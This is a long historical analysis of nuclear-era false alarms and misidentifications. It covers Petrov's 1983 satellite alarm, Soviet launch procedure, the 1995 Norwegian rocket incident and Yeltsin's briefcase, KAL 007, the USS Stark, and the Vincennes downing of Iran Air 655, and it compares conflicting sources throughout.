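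Some retellings say Petrov broke the rules by keeping silent. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches, then says that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. He almost certainly made the call, because General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded his unit, also described it. Sobinov's recollections appear in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a volume of Russian military memoirs (Поздеев, 2019).

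Sources disagree on whether the report itself broke any rules. According to the BBC, the protocol required the duty officer to rely on the computer's readings, but Sobinov wrote that Petrov and his crew had followed their instructions. Petrov had written the procedure himself, and The Register (2013) quotes him as saying, "We did what we had to do." His superiors reprimanded him only for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm, when he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other. Without those entries, historians lack the record most likely to settle the timing of events.

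Lebedev's article also says that Petrov sat over a red button marked "START", which would have launched a counter-strike. The story probably came from a translation error. The Russian word *start* means a rocket launch, and the illuminated panel showed that an American launch had been detected. According to Podvig's account of the command system, nobody at Serpukhov-15 could have fired a missile.

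### What the Soviet generals remembered

The Russian volume includes recollections by three generals. Votintsev commanded the branch, and Sobinov reached the control centre soon after Petrov reported. Yevgeny Gavrilin worked for the defence ministry directorate that ordered the equipment, and served on an inquiry into a false alarm, which he does not date.

| | Votintsev | Sobinov | Gavrilin |
|---|---|---|---|
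| Date | July 1983 | Night of 25–26 September 1983 | Not given |
| What the system indicated | A mass launch | Launches of single missiles | A threat of the highest level |
| How far the alarm went | Petrov kept it from early-warning headquarters | Headquarters received it, then Petrov's report that it was false | It stayed inside the warning system |
| Cause | Software not ready for high solar activity | Not given | A satellite's view passing between light and shadow |
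| Head of the inquiry | General Varennikov | Not given | General Shabanov |

Sobinov is the best witness of the three to the night, because he was there soon afterwards and his date matches Petrov's. Votintsev's "July" is probably a slip of memory. Gavrilin may be describing another alarm, since he names a different chairman of the inquiry and says the chief designer, Anatoly Savin, was on leave, whereas Votintsev lists Savin as a deputy chairman of the inquiry and Sobinov says he came to the control centre.

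All three men had interests to protect. During Gavrilin's inquiry, Votintsev's officers blamed the designers, while the designers' representatives blamed the crew. Gavrilin says he argued with Votintsev for three days and nights before they agreed on a cause. Petrov complained of similar pressure, telling an interviewer in 2004 that if the army had decorated him, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the faulty system.

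The most important disagreement is over how far the alarm travelled. Votintsev wrote that Petrov had stopped it at his own post, but he told Lebedev that Petrov informed "all the command posts" that the alarm was false. Petrov would have had little reason to tell them unless they had already received it. According to Hoffman's interview, the alert went automatically to the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces. Forden and colleagues inferred the same from Petrov's memory of calls asking him for more information. Podvig also thinks that the alarm went automatically to the General Staff and that Petrov's assessment followed it.

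### How sunlight imitated a missile launch

Votintsev recalled that Oko's satellites, besides watching for missiles, detected thousands of aircraft taking off on afterburner every day.

Forden and colleagues worked out what probably happened. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 km above northern Europe, near the highest point of its orbit. From there, it viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, at the edge of the visible Earth. The designers had chosen this angle so that sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds would have to pass through a long stretch of air, which absorbs infrared light. The background would stay dark, and a missile climbing above the densest air would stand out.

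High clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana could have defeated this arrangement, because much less air lay between them and the satellite. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, which weakens it. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight directly at the satellite. As different clouds did so, the computer counted one launch after another.

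Forden and colleagues called this explanation a guess based on their own analysis, but later articles, including some by Russia Matters and RFE/RL, present it as established. The explanation fits what little is known of the official inquiry, which reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. It also fits the remedy, since in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup so that it could always see the missile fields from two very different angles.

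This is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's statement that Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first. A second satellite at another angle should not have received the same reflections, and if the crew could already compare two views, the 1984 remedy would have been less necessary. Petrov may instead have compared several readings from the same satellite.

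### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed too few missiles. He had learned in training to expect hundreds in an American first strike. He told Lebedev that the United States had a thousand missiles ready and that five "wouldn't wipe us out". The low count was available to him within minutes and was strong evidence against a planned all-out attack.

The small number of missiles was weaker evidence against an accidental launch, or against the possibility that more missiles would follow. A small attack on the leadership was also conceivable. Blair (2014) mentions declassified American studies which found that a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy the leadership of the United States. A Soviet officer could have feared a similar American strike on the Soviet leadership, although missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice for it because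 they would have taken half an hour to arrive.

Petrov also knew that the system was new and faulty. Chatham House reports that twelve Oko satellites had already failed and that he had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. These faults gave him reason to doubt the alarm, because an alarm from a system that often goes wrong is less likely to be real.

The alert's reliability rating, the highest possible, made Petrov more suspicious. An alert had to pass 28 or 29 checks to earn that rating, and he doubted that this one could have done so under the conditions that night. He also had this evidence at the time, but an officer who didn't know the software could not have used it and would have had good reason to take the rating as proof of an attack.

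In Podvig's account, the visual check failed to confirm the launches, and Petrov then reported a false alarm. Chatham House, however, says that poor weather prevented visual verification. The absence of a visible flame would have been evidence against a launch only if the operators had a clear view of the missile field. The picture also came from the satellite's own sensors. It could expose a software error, but it was not independent confirmation, because a sensor fault could have affected both the picture and the computer's result.

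Russia Matters, Chatham House and Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, also list the lack of ground radar detections among Petrov's reasons. This cannot have been good evidence when he made his report, because the radars could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, about 15 minutes later than the satellites. If he decided within five minutes, the radar screens would have been just as empty in a real attack. Even ten minutes, the figure Russia Matters gives, would have been too short. The lack of radar tracks became informative about 15 minutes after the first siren, when it supported a report he had already made.

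He also thought that the United States was unlikely to attack without warning. Relations "couldn't have been any worse", he told the Sun Journal, but someone would have to be "completely crazy" to launch such an attack. He could make this judgment about the base rate of attacks before the siren sounded.

Petrov told Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". The feeling was probably his quick, partly unconscious summary of the reasons above, shaped by years of experience with the system, and it was not further evidence.

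Petrov gave the often-quoted odds of 50–50 to the BBC thirty years after the alarm. In 2004 he had said that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. These statements describe his confidence as he remembered it, but they do not explain his choice. He came closer to explaining it in another remark to Lebedev, saying that whenever he came on duty he imagined being responsible for starting a third world war and resolved that he would not be. That resolution was based on which mistake would be worse, not on any evidence about whether missiles were in the air.

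If Petrov did think the odds were even, he reported more certainty than he felt. The Sun Journal describes him telling his superiors "in a firm voice" that there was no attack. NORAD's confidence ratings, by contrast, gave its commander's superiors some idea of how much doubt remained. But a hesitant report from Petrov might have alarmed his superiors more than the facts justified.

Even odds were probably too pessimistic in any case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tension had raised the chance of a surprise American attack in 1983 to one in fifty, and that the new satellites produced one serious false alarm a year. An alarm would then have had about a one-in-fifty chance of being real, even before considering that this one showed only five missiles.

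### What Soviet procedure required before a launch

The Soviet Union settled its basic nuclear strategy in the late 1960s, after a disagreement between rival missile design bureaus so fierce that people called it the "small civil war". The government appointed a commission to resolve the dispute. According to Podvig, the Soviet leadership considered launch on warning but rejected it in favour of a "deep second strike", which meant absorbing an attack and retaliating with the surviving missiles.

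Two facts made this choice reasonable. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Soviet leaders did not have to launch early to avoid losing them. The Soviet Union also had no radars far beyond its borders, so its radar warnings came late. Forden and colleagues estimated that the ground radars gave leaders up to 15 minutes, and that the new satellites might extend this to 30. Podvig now argues that the satellites did not give leaders more time to decide. The satellites could report a launch earlier, but leaders who wanted confirmation from a second source still had to wait for the radars.

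As Podvig reconstructs the procedure, a launch in response to an alarm would have taken five steps:

1. The satellite centre's alarm went to the headquarters of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. Some types of alarm probably went up the chain automatically, and each level's assessment followed.
2. The General Staff's duty officer validated the alarm and called the leadership on a secure network named Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
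3. If the leaders agreed, they issued a "preliminary command". In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command changed this by opening the channels through which such an order could pass.
4. The General Staff waited for positive confirmation of an attack, which would normally be the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
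5. The leaders could then order a launch, or decide against one. They might not have retaliated for a single explosion if they thought it was an accident.

In Podvig's account, the third step includes portable terminals called Cheget, or "nuclear suitcases". Boris Yeltsin said he had used one after a Norwegian research rocket caused an alarm in 1995.

The preliminary command was not an order to fire, so leaders might have issued it on fairly weak evidence. The command would also have given a reserve command post conditional authority to order a launch through Perimeter, the system of command rockets. Blair writes that this system automated retaliation. Podvig replies, citing Soviet documents, that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s but never adopted it, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

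At the time of Petrov's alarm, the Soviet military was starting to change its plans so that it could fire surviving missiles while an attack was still under way. It strengthened its silos so that missiles could launch after warheads had struck nearby. This "launch from under attack" would have shortened the wait before retaliating, but it still relied on detecting the first explosions.

Russia's declared policy now goes further. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use if there is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to mass launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the actual procedure has changed little and that the wording is partly meant to keep adversaries uncertain. He adds that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

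### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button" even if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Officers at three higher command posts would still have had to accept a warning of five missiles from a new satellite system, and the political leaders would have had to agree with them. Even then, on Podvig's account, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command. No explosions would have followed, so the forces would have had no confirmation on which to fire.

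Two earlier Soviet false alarms support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting Party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer mistook the path of an American missile, used for calibration, for a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to begin the launch procedure.

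In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Officers at all but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it, which makes it less likely that only Petrov could have doubted the computer in 1983. Petrov believed otherwise, telling the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that the authorities were "lucky it was me". Chatham House, which uses the case to draw lessons about human oversight of AI, also gives great weight to his scientific background. But the people who dismissed the other alarms were presumably soldiers too.

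Such doubt can fail, as it did in the same episode when the officers at one centre put their unit on alert. In January 1978, the alarm was not cancelled until a few minutes before the expected impact. Leaders following a launch-on-warning policy would have had to decide before then whether to launch.

Podvig's argument therefore depends heavily on how the Soviet Union meant to use its missiles, and not every specialist agrees with him. Blair held that the Soviets had followed the United States into an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. A text posted on RallyPoint reports that Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that several sources must confirm an attack before nuclear retaliation. This supports Podvig only weakly, because a government has good reason to give such an assurance, and two kinds of sensor could satisfy the rule before any warhead exploded.

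On balance, Podvig has the better case. He describes the individual steps of the procedure and explains why Soviet geography made launch on warning so risky. Chatham House also accepts that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack. Still, Podvig acknowledges that the equipment would have allowed a launch on warning. Frightened leaders could therefore have launched early even if the plan was to wait for explosions. He also finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, but this is weak reassurance because so few records are available.

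A confirmed warning could have done harm even without causing a launch. The preliminary command would have enabled Soviet forces to fire, which they could not do without it, at a time when each side suspected the other of preparing to attack. American intelligence might have noticed the change and responded. Petrov's report made it easier for the officers above him to dismiss the alarm and gave them no reason to issue the command.

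Petrov could not know how those officers would react. He believed that nobody would be able to correct his mistake if he made one, and that nobody would have criticised him for passing on what the computer showed. Podvig told Korducki that contradicting the computer took "courage and guts", because the Soviets were fiercely proud of their automated warning system and the hierarchy was rigid. Petrov made a good decision with the information he had, even if other people would probably have caught the error before it led to war.

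### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

Twenty-five days earlier, on 1 September 1983, the Soviet Air Defence Forces had mistakenly shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Petrov's early-warning army belonged to the same service.

Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage. According to Chatham House, an error made while the aircraft was on autopilot took it into Soviet airspace near the Kamchatka Peninsula. That night, Soviet radar operators were tracking an American RC-135, a four-engined spy plane waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. The two aircraft crossed paths on the radar, and the system "somehow lost the RC-135 and picked up the 747". The test did not take place and the RC-135 flew home, but the controllers were now following the airliner, which they took for a spy plane.

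The controllers tried to identify the aircraft by counting its engines. Even in clear weather this could not have corrected their mistake, because a 747 has four engines, as did the spy plane they took it for. Gennadi Osipovich, a fighter pilot following the airliner, reported that it had flashing lights, which would not be expected on an aircraft trying to spy unseen. His report did not change the controllers' minds, and Osipovich fired when ordered to.

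Chatham House suggests that the hostility of 1983 made Soviet officers more ready to believe in an American attack. That may help explain the shootdown, but Petrov worked under the same tension and in the same service. The controllers had a more specific reason for their error, since a spy plane had been in the area that night and the airliner appeared where they expected to find it. Petrov's computer reported a nuclear attack by five missiles, which he did not expect.

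The two cases also differed in whether the person with the contrary evidence made the judgment. Petrov knew the software's weaknesses and made the assessment himself. Only Osipovich was close enough to see the airliner's lights, but people on the ground made the decision. They also risked much less by being wrong, because a mistaken order to shoot would destroy one aircraft, while Petrov believed that a mistaken confirmation might start a nuclear war.

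## The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a large rocket climbing from the coast of northern Norway. The radar tracked it correctly. Unlike Petrov in 1983, who had to decide whether there were any missiles, the Russian officers had to decide what the rocket was and where it was going.

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, called the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated its danger at three out of ten and thought it highly unlikely that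 the alarm had reached Yeltsin.

### A research rocket that looked like a Trident

The rocket was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons, according to *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995). It lifted off from the Andøya range at 06:24 GMT, rose to about 1,500 km and came down 23 minutes after launch in the sea off Spitsbergen, far to the north. Norwegian officials told the Los Angeles Times that it never came within 185 miles of the Russian border (*‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe*, 1995). The range had launched more than 600 research rockets before, but none as large.

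Forden and colleagues worked out why the rocket resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The Russian radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, could detect only objects above its horizon. The first two stages fell away too low to be detected. The third burned out below the horizon but coasted up into view, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then had roughly the height and speed of a Trident on its second stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at about the point where a Trident would.

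The rocket was flying away from Russia, but that did not rule out an attack. Its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded the Russian radars and hidden a larger attack following it.

The launch site was better evidence that the rocket was harmless. Hundreds of rockets had been launched from Andøya and none had been an attack, so another one from there was very probably scientific. However, if a radar first detects a rocket when it is already above the horizon, the operators may not be able to determine whether it came from a launch pad on the coast or a submarine offshore. The crew had also never tracked such a large rocket from Andøya.

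### The notice that never reached the radar crews

On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets, including a four-stage Black Brant XII. It gave the areas where the stages would fall, but only a range of possible launch dates, 15 January to 10 February, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. The ministry told the embassies that they need not reply, so it could not know whether the information had reached the people who needed it.

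Higgins adds that Norway posted a notice on the international aviation network and announced the time and place by marine radio on the day of the launch. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that morning.

The letter probably reached the Russian Defence Ministry, although US Senator Pat Roberts later said that it "got lost in the mail". In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, the Russian foreign ministry official Yury Fokin said that his ministry had passed the notice to the Defence Ministry on 28 December and again on 30 December. Fokin was defending his own department, but he gave exact dates, and the Defence Ministry declined to comment. The failure therefore most likely occurred somewhere between the Defence Ministry and the radar crews. Someone there may also have read the letter and expected another small rocket.

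No treaty provided a second route for the warning. Chatham House notes that the 1988 American–Soviet agreement to give notice of missile launches did not cover a scientific rocket, and that Norway had no direct link to Moscow like the one between the American and Russian risk reduction centres.

### From detection to stand-down

Russia has never officially disclosed what happened next. David Hoffman published the fullest account in the Washington Post three years later. Roberts (1998) had it printed in the Congressional Record as part of a Senate speech, *NATO Expansion*. Hoffman's main source for the sequence of events was Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the nuclear briefcase.

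According to Devyanin, the radar operators feared a reprimand if they sent out a false alarm. But they remembered Mathias Rust, the German teenager who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. A missile on that track could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty passed the alert upwards rather than risk taking the blame for a disaster. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes Devyanin as saying that the duty officers worked "according to plan", as they had in dozens of drills.

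If Devyanin is right, the crew's report was accurate. Petrov had sounded surer than he was, but these officers reported their uncertainty along with the track. "Unidentified" was a fair description of a rocket nobody had told them about, though Chatham House calls the operators' first assessment mistaken.

The times at either end of the episode are well documented. Those in between are not.

| Time (GMT) | Event | Evidence |
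|---|---|---|
| 06:24 | The rocket lifts off | Norwegian range, in Higgins |
| Not recorded | The radar crew detects it and sends an alert | Russian officers and officials, who give no time |
| Not recorded | The alert reaches Yeltsin, "within minutes" in most versions | Yeltsin's own statement; disputed |
| After about 8 minutes | Officers conclude that the rocket is heading out to sea | Blair and two co-authors in 1997, who give no source |
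| After about 10 minutes | Russian leaders end the alert | Forden and colleagues, repeating an unnamed report |
| 06:48 | The rocket lands | Russian air-defence source, in the Los Angeles Times |
| 13:15 | The Interfax news agency reports that Russian forces have shot down a combat missile | Los Angeles Times |
| About 14:05 | Interfax corrects the story | Los Angeles Times |

The eight-minute figure comes from *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), which puts it only a few minutes short of the deadline for responding to an attack. The article does not specify whether the eight minutes run from launch or from detection. It also includes a minute-by-minute chart that starts with the real rocket and continues into an imagined nuclear war. The chart marks where the fiction begins, but a careless reader could easily mistake imagined times for real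 ones. Hoffman instead uses eight minutes for the time a Russian president would have to decide in any attack.

Other versions are harder to believe. A Russian newspaper reported in 2020 that the crisis had lasted about half an hour, which is longer than the rocket's flight. HISTORY.com's *Russia activates its nuclear command systems for the first time* (2010) says Russian commanders estimated that the missile was minutes from Moscow. Yeltsin, by contrast, claimed that they knew "in a minute" where it would land.

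Yeltsin was probably exaggerating, but a quick answer was possible. Hoffman writes that the last stage burned out 93 seconds after launch. The rocket then coasted, and a radar can calculate where a coasting object will land from a short stretch of its path. Officers at the warning station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that they had quickly seen it was heading towards Spitsbergen. Their superiors may have kept watching longer because a Trident could still have had a motor to fire, or because an explosion meant to blind the radars could have happened far from Russia.

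Russia's early-warning satellites were observing the American missile fields and detected no launches, so no mass attack by land-based missiles was following the rocket. The satellites could not rule out more Tridents, because they did not cover the parts of the Atlantic and Pacific where the submarines patrolled.

### What the Cheget does and does not permit

The Cheget, the briefcase Yeltsin described as having a "button", is a communications terminal, and a president cannot launch a missile from it. In 1995 Yeltsin had one of the three, and Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, had the others. When an alert came through, the three men could talk to one another and follow the missile's track.

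They could also use the terminals to give permission for a launch, known in Soviet procedure as the "preliminary command". Valery Yarynich, a retired rocket forces colonel quoted by Chatham House, wrote that a launch still required the military, starting with the crews at the General Staff's command posts. Specialists disagree about whether giving permission required one briefcase or all three. Hoffman adds that in some circumstances the General Staff could act without the president's permission.

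"Activating" the Cheget can therefore mean taking part in a conference call or enabling the forces to fire. Yeltsin claimed only the first. In The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, he said he had contacted Grachev and the generals at once and that they had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". Podvig points out that no account of the incident suggests that anyone issued the preliminary command.

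### Did Yeltsin use the briefcase that day?

Devyanin said the command system had gone into "combat mode" and that Yeltsin spoke to the other two holders. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, also wrote that the alert had reached the briefcase. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms-control expert, said the same in PBS Frontline's *Alexander Pikayev*. None of these men is known to have been with Yeltsin that morning, and they may have been repeating his announcement.

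Podvig now thinks the announcement was probably untrue. He writes that no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed it. He also writes that there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch, citing a 2014 message from Bruce Blair, who had published the briefcase story in 1997. Podvig once accepted the story too. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that Yeltsin had been directly involved, and ten years after the launch, in his PONARS Eurasia memo *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he still wrote that the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command.

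Yeltsin had reasons to invent or embellish the story. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system also had a motive. According to Izvestia, they were resisting a plan to put them under the rocket forces, and the alarm let them show the president how useful they were. Higgins reported that, within days of the launch, some Western military observers in Moscow suspected Yeltsin had made the story up.

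He was also a poor witness, since he said the rocket was "not so big" when it was the largest ever launched from Andøya. But the evidence for a staged demonstration is thin, and there was little time for one. Yeltsin made his claim on 26 January at the start of a day trip to Lipetsk, south of Moscow, so the officers would have had to show him the terminal early that day or after he had spoken.

### How dangerous was it?

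Pry's case rests on the claim that Yeltsin was the first leader of a nuclear power to open his nuclear briefcase while facing what seemed a real threat and able to order a launch immediately. Podvig thinks the alarm probably stopped at the headquarters of the early-warning army, in which case Yeltsin was never in that position.

Podvig also argues, as he does about 1983, that the procedure would have prevented a launch even if the alarm had reached the top leadership, especially because it concerned a single missile. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Defence Ministry research institute, went further and told Hoffman there had been no danger, "none at all". He thought civilised leaders might find it impossible to order a launch even on a warning of a massive attack. Dvorkin had an official's interest in reassuring foreigners, and his argument depends on the character of whoever is in charge.

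Blair and colleagues describe a military under much more pressure to fire early. Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and most of its truck-mounted missiles sat in garages, where an American strike could destroy them. American, British and French submarines were close enough to hit Moscow within 15 minutes, so the Russians had to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders within that time. On this view, Russian leaders could not count on retaliating after absorbing an attack.

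These conditions would have made a convincing warning of a large attack very dangerous, but they matter less for a warning of one rocket when satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. Podvig's low rating is therefore more persuasive for this alarm, although it relies on his account of how Russia planned to use its missiles.

The evidence about Russian forces also suggests that the alert was limited. Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces received a signal to increase their readiness, but Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert, but not a full one. He called it "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness", which sounds more like closer monitoring than preparation to fire.

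### Doubt, tracking and a calm year

Popular accounts often credit Yeltsin's scepticism. According to NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase*, he did not believe the attack was real and decided to stand down. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, wrote in 2013 that senior officers had probably told Yeltsin he must launch, and that he concluded the radars were wrong. Neither source gives evidence for its version, and the radars were not wrong. Yeltsin wanted credit for the episode, so if he had overruled his generals, he would have had good reason to say so. Instead, he boasted about how quickly they had tracked the rocket.

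The tracking explains most of the outcome. More data resolved the alarm, as in March 1980, when American officers watched Soviet test missiles until they came down in Kamchatka. Nobody had to reject what the equipment showed, but people did have to allow time for the tracking. The radar crew helped by reporting an unidentified missile when they could have reported an attack. Waiting was an acceptable risk because the rocket was alone and heading north. A missile aimed at the Kola Peninsula would have landed before either of the reported stand-down times.

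It is harder to say how much the political climate helped. Russia and the United States had agreed a year earlier to stop aiming missiles at each other. Waller (1997) records in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* that President Clinton told Congress the night before the launch that no Russian missile was pointed at American children. Blair and colleagues thought that better relations should make leaders on both sides more inclined to question a warning. That is reasonable, since a surprise attack was less likely in 1995 than in 1983, but there is no record of any Russian officer using this argument on the day. Good relations also did not stop the crew from raising the alarm, or Yeltsin from suggesting that someone had launched the rocket to test Russia's defences. Theodore Postol, one of Forden's co-authors, told Hoffman that if people were this alert when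 there was no crisis, one could imagine how they would be at a time of high tension.

Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident. In January 1999, Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket, which Norway had again announced in advance. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*, a spokesman for the Russian missile forces said the same day that the rocket's path had posed no threat.

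## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers had about four minutes, during a gun battle, to decide whether an aircraft approaching his ship was a threat, and he knew that another American captain in the Gulf had reacted too late the year before. By contrast, the Russian officers who tracked the Norwegian rocket in 1995 could wait because it was flying away from them.

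### The attack on the USS Stark

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter mistakenly fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released, shows that the crew knew about the aircraft long before it fired but did not treat it as a threat.

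An American radar plane had been reporting the Mirage for about an hour. The *Stark*'s own radar detected it at 20:58 local time, 70 nautical miles away, and an operator followed it until the first missile hit at 21:09. At 21:03 a sailor asked to send a standard radio warning. The tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, told him, "No, wait". The fighter turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody noticed for about two minutes, and by then the pilot was launching his first missile. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and thought it was something on the surface. The *Stark* sent two radio warnings at 21:08 but never fired a weapon.

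The ship's receivers also picked up the Mirage's radar. A U.S. Naval Institute article published a year after the attack describes two "lock-ons", when the radar stopped scanning and fixed on the ship. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew judged one signal to be the type a plane uses for searching, not for launching a missile. It is less clear whether any equipment detected the missiles themselves. The operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because it sounded too easily and distracted him from other work. Neither he nor a second operator saw a missile warning on the screen.

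The crew had reason to expect Iraqi aircraft to be harmless. The Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi missions against shipping in the previous nine months, and none had hit an American warship. Moncrief's team therefore prepared to collect data for a routine report on the flight. An attack was unlikely, but that did not justify omitting a radio call that would have taken almost no effort. Three days earlier, a Mirage had come within 39 miles of the destroyer USS *Coontz*. Its crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear and put a missile on the launcher. The aircraft never turned towards the ship.

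The Navy reprimanded Moncrief and the *Stark*'s captain, Glenn Brindel. Moncrief resigned and Brindel asked to retire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

The attack on the *Stark* changed captains' expectations more than it changed their orders. The *Stark*'s orders already included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack", which also applied to the *Vincennes* in 1988. After the attack, commanders stressed to every captain his clear duty to protect his ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown, listed the *Stark* attack among the main grounds for Rogers's decision to fire.

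### A gun battle beneath an air route

Rogers had other reasons to expect an attack from the air. In late June, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport on the Strait of Hormuz, and American commanders had warned of an unusual assault over the 4 July weekend. During a battle in the same waters on 18 April, eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas. One kept approaching an American warship despite repeated warnings, and the ship fired on and damaged it.

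The F-14 was built to fight other aircraft. Samuel Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, writes that nobody had intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles, although analysts thought it possible (Cox, 2018, in *The Fog of War*).

Bandar Abbas was also a civilian airport, with ten airline flights scheduled for 3 July. The Department of Defense report lists one F-14 patrol a day from there over the previous eight days, so an aircraft taking off on an ordinary morning was much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The gun battle made a fighter more likely than usual, but nobody could have said by how much.

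The battle began after the *Vincennes* sent a helicopter to observe Iranian gunboats, and the helicopter's crew reported that one of the boats had fired at them. The *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* headed for the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Air traffic controllers had previously warned airlines about fighting in the strait, but they did not warn this pilot.

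At 06:50 a round jammed in one of the *Vincennes*'s two main guns. The ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew watched the radar displays. Rogers considered the boats the more immediate danger and gave them most of his attention. He relied on his air-warfare adviser, who sat beside him, for information about aircraft.

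### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The *Vincennes*'s Aegis tapes recorded the position, height and transponder codes of every track, and most of the buttons operators pressed. Fogarty's team compared the tapes with testimony and radio recordings, but had to estimate some of the times in the right-hand column.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What the crew reported or did |
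|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet; Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots; Mode III only | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14; a colleague labels the track "F-14" on a large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare adviser tells headquarters that an F-14 is approaching; another officer suggests that it may be an airliner |
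| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Rogers decides not to fire when the aircraft reaches 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reports of altitude are correct until about 15 miles; then a crewman reports a descent |
| 06:54:05 | Under 12 miles, above 12,300 feet, about 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
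| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits; the ship later reports shooting down an F-14 that was descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots |

The Aegis data correctly showed an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off and transmitted a Mode III code, the kind airliners use. The tapes and the testimony from the frigate USS *Sides* agreed on both points.

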